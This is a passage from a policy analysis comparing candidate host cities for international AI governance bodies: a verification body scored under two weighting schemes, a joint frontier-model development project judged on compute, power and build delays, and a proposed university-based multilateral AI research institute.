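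The case for Nairobi is strongest for a secretariat that helps countries write AI rules and train officials, because it would be close to the people it works with. A more modest step would be to make Nairobi the third meeting place for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after Geneva and New York. The General Assembly could do this in its 2027 review without creating an institution. One could make a similar case for Kigali, which the UN was also exploring as a site for relocated offices in 2025, but Kigali has no UN headquarters to build on.

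### A verification body

If a verification body is meant to check both American and Chinese developers, both governments must accept its host, which rules out the US and Shanghai. London and South Korea remain candidates only if China tolerates their alliances with Washington, and members should ask Beijing directly before they spend money on a site. Members should then rank the remaining candidates on legal protection, control of entry and security. They should also set a minimum standard for each of these, since no state should accept a laboratory whose servers the host can search. Compute, closeness to companies and cost matter least.

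States will disagree about that order, so this section uses two sets of weights to test how much the result depends on it. The first set favors trust, giving 30% to acceptability, 20% each to legal protection and security, 15% to control of entry, and 5% to each of the other three criteria. The second favors access to technology, giving 25% to closeness to AI companies, 20% each to security and to compute and power, 10% each to acceptability, legal protection and control of entry, and 5% to cost.

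Each total is the weighted average of the scores in the earlier table. For Geneva under the first set, the sum is:

0.30 × 5 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.05 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 4.10

| Candidate | Weights that favor trust | Weights that favor access |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva** | 4.10 | 3.05 |
| **Vienna** | 3.80 | 2.65 |
| **Singapore** | 3.60 | 3.20 |
| **London** | 3.55 | 3.60 |
| **South Korea** | 3.25 | 3.20 |
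| **UAE** | 2.65 | 2.60 |
| **United States** | 2.60 | 3.75 |
| **Shanghai** | 1.90 | 2.45 |

Geneva ranks first under the first set of weights but fifth under the second, which puts the US first even though China would almost certainly refuse an American site. A weighted average lets excellent data centers make up for the absence of a superpower, which they cannot do in practice. Members should therefore rule out sites that a superpower would refuse before adding up any scores.

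With the US and Shanghai removed, London leads under the second set of weights. Geneva and London tie at the midpoint between the two sets, where acceptability counts for 20% and closeness to companies for 15%. If China then rejected London too, South Korea and Singapore would share first place under the second set, 0.15 ahead of Geneva. Changing one security score by one point moves a total by 0.20, so a 0.15 lead is too small to decide the choice.

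The weights that favor trust fit this function better. Branch offices in San Francisco, London and a Chinese city could bring testers close to the companies, but they can't secure the consent of a government that distrusts the host. Geneva therefore looks like the best site on present evidence, with Vienna close behind. If Austria made spying on international organizations a crime, and this raised Vienna's security score from 2 to 3, Vienna's total would rise to 4.00, 0.10 behind Geneva's. The IAEA's experience nearby could then be a reasonable basis for choosing Vienna.

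Singapore is the best alternative if members want a site outside Europe. Unlike Geneva, it would need promises of an American license for the laboratory's chips and a hosting law that reassures states with no embassy in Singapore.

If only the US and its allies joined the body, London would instead be the obvious choice. China's view would no longer rule out any location, and London's testers already work with most of the companies concerned.

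### A joint development project

Most candidates cannot meet the compute and power needs of a project that trains frontier models. The host must be able to supply a gigawatt or more within a few years and get permission to fill the data centers with leading chips. Geneva, Vienna and Singapore cannot do this, and London probably cannot either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than the single site at New Carlisle.

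China has enough electricity, but a project there would depend on domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if the company cannot get foreign memory. South Korea's case rests mainly on planned capacity. Epoch AI's database listed a planned site of up to 3 GW in the southwest, due for completion in 2028, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major operating concentration of AI chips in the country in June 2026. The remaining candidates are the US and the UAE.

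How soon a data center can open matters more than its electricity price when choosing between candidate locations. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data center in ten countries, including the US, the UAE, the UK and South Korea. In that model, opening an American data center a year late reduces its value by $543 million, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million over its lifetime. The average project takes about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the US, and Germany is the slowest of the ten.

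The model measures commercial returns, and much of the loss from delay is computing time that the owner cannot sell. The dollar figures therefore do not transfer directly to a joint project, which might sell nothing. Delay would still harm such a project, because its AI models would fall further behind those of private companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also acknowledge that a 100 MW site is far below the scale of frontier training.

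The UAE's two-month advantage in the model does not account for the war with Iran. An 18-month delay would drop the country from first to fourth, and a physical attack would be worse than a delay because the project's chips would take years to replace. The US is therefore the stronger main site, although a one-year delay, which local moratoriums could cause, would put it behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

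Security and legal protection should decide where a second campus goes. The partners would want it outside the US, because an American host could take everything if every campus were on its soil. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Partners with their own campus would have similar leverage inside a project. Finland and Canada do well enough in the model to be listed as candidates for that campus, ahead of any European city among the eight.

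### Stanford's proposal for a research institute

*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, May 2022) proposed a much smaller joint project, a Multilateral AI Research Institute at an American university. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, had recommended such an institute in 2021. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, worked out how it could operate.

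The institute would have its own laboratory for research on AI and its governance, and would run fellowships, workshops and residencies. The US National Science Foundation would provide core support through a cooperative agreement, a form of funding in which the agency stays involved in the work. Like-minded allies would help fund and govern the institute. Later, the US could turn it into a federally funded research and development center, the legal form of several American national laboratories.

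Zhang and colleagues prefer a university because it already has offices, administrators and researchers from many disciplines, so the institute could start sooner. They also expect a university to protect the institute's academic independence. They cite a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited. This is decent evidence for international collaboration, though strong researchers may simply attract more foreign partners. It is weak evidence for a single site, since the co-authors could have worked from their own countries.

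According to the proposal, hosting the institute would strengthen the US position as a center of AI research and governance. Other members might find that harder to accept in 2026 than in 2022. A university has no immunity, its foreign researchers need American visas, and Congress could cut the foundation's budget in any year. Turning the institute into a federal research center would tie it even more closely to the US government.

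These weaknesses matter less if the institute publishes its work and holds no secret model weights. Allied researchers could study safety methods on open models, close to the companies that might adopt them, and could take their results home if the funding stopped. China's absence would also do less harm than it would in an inspectorate, because Chinese researchers could read the papers.
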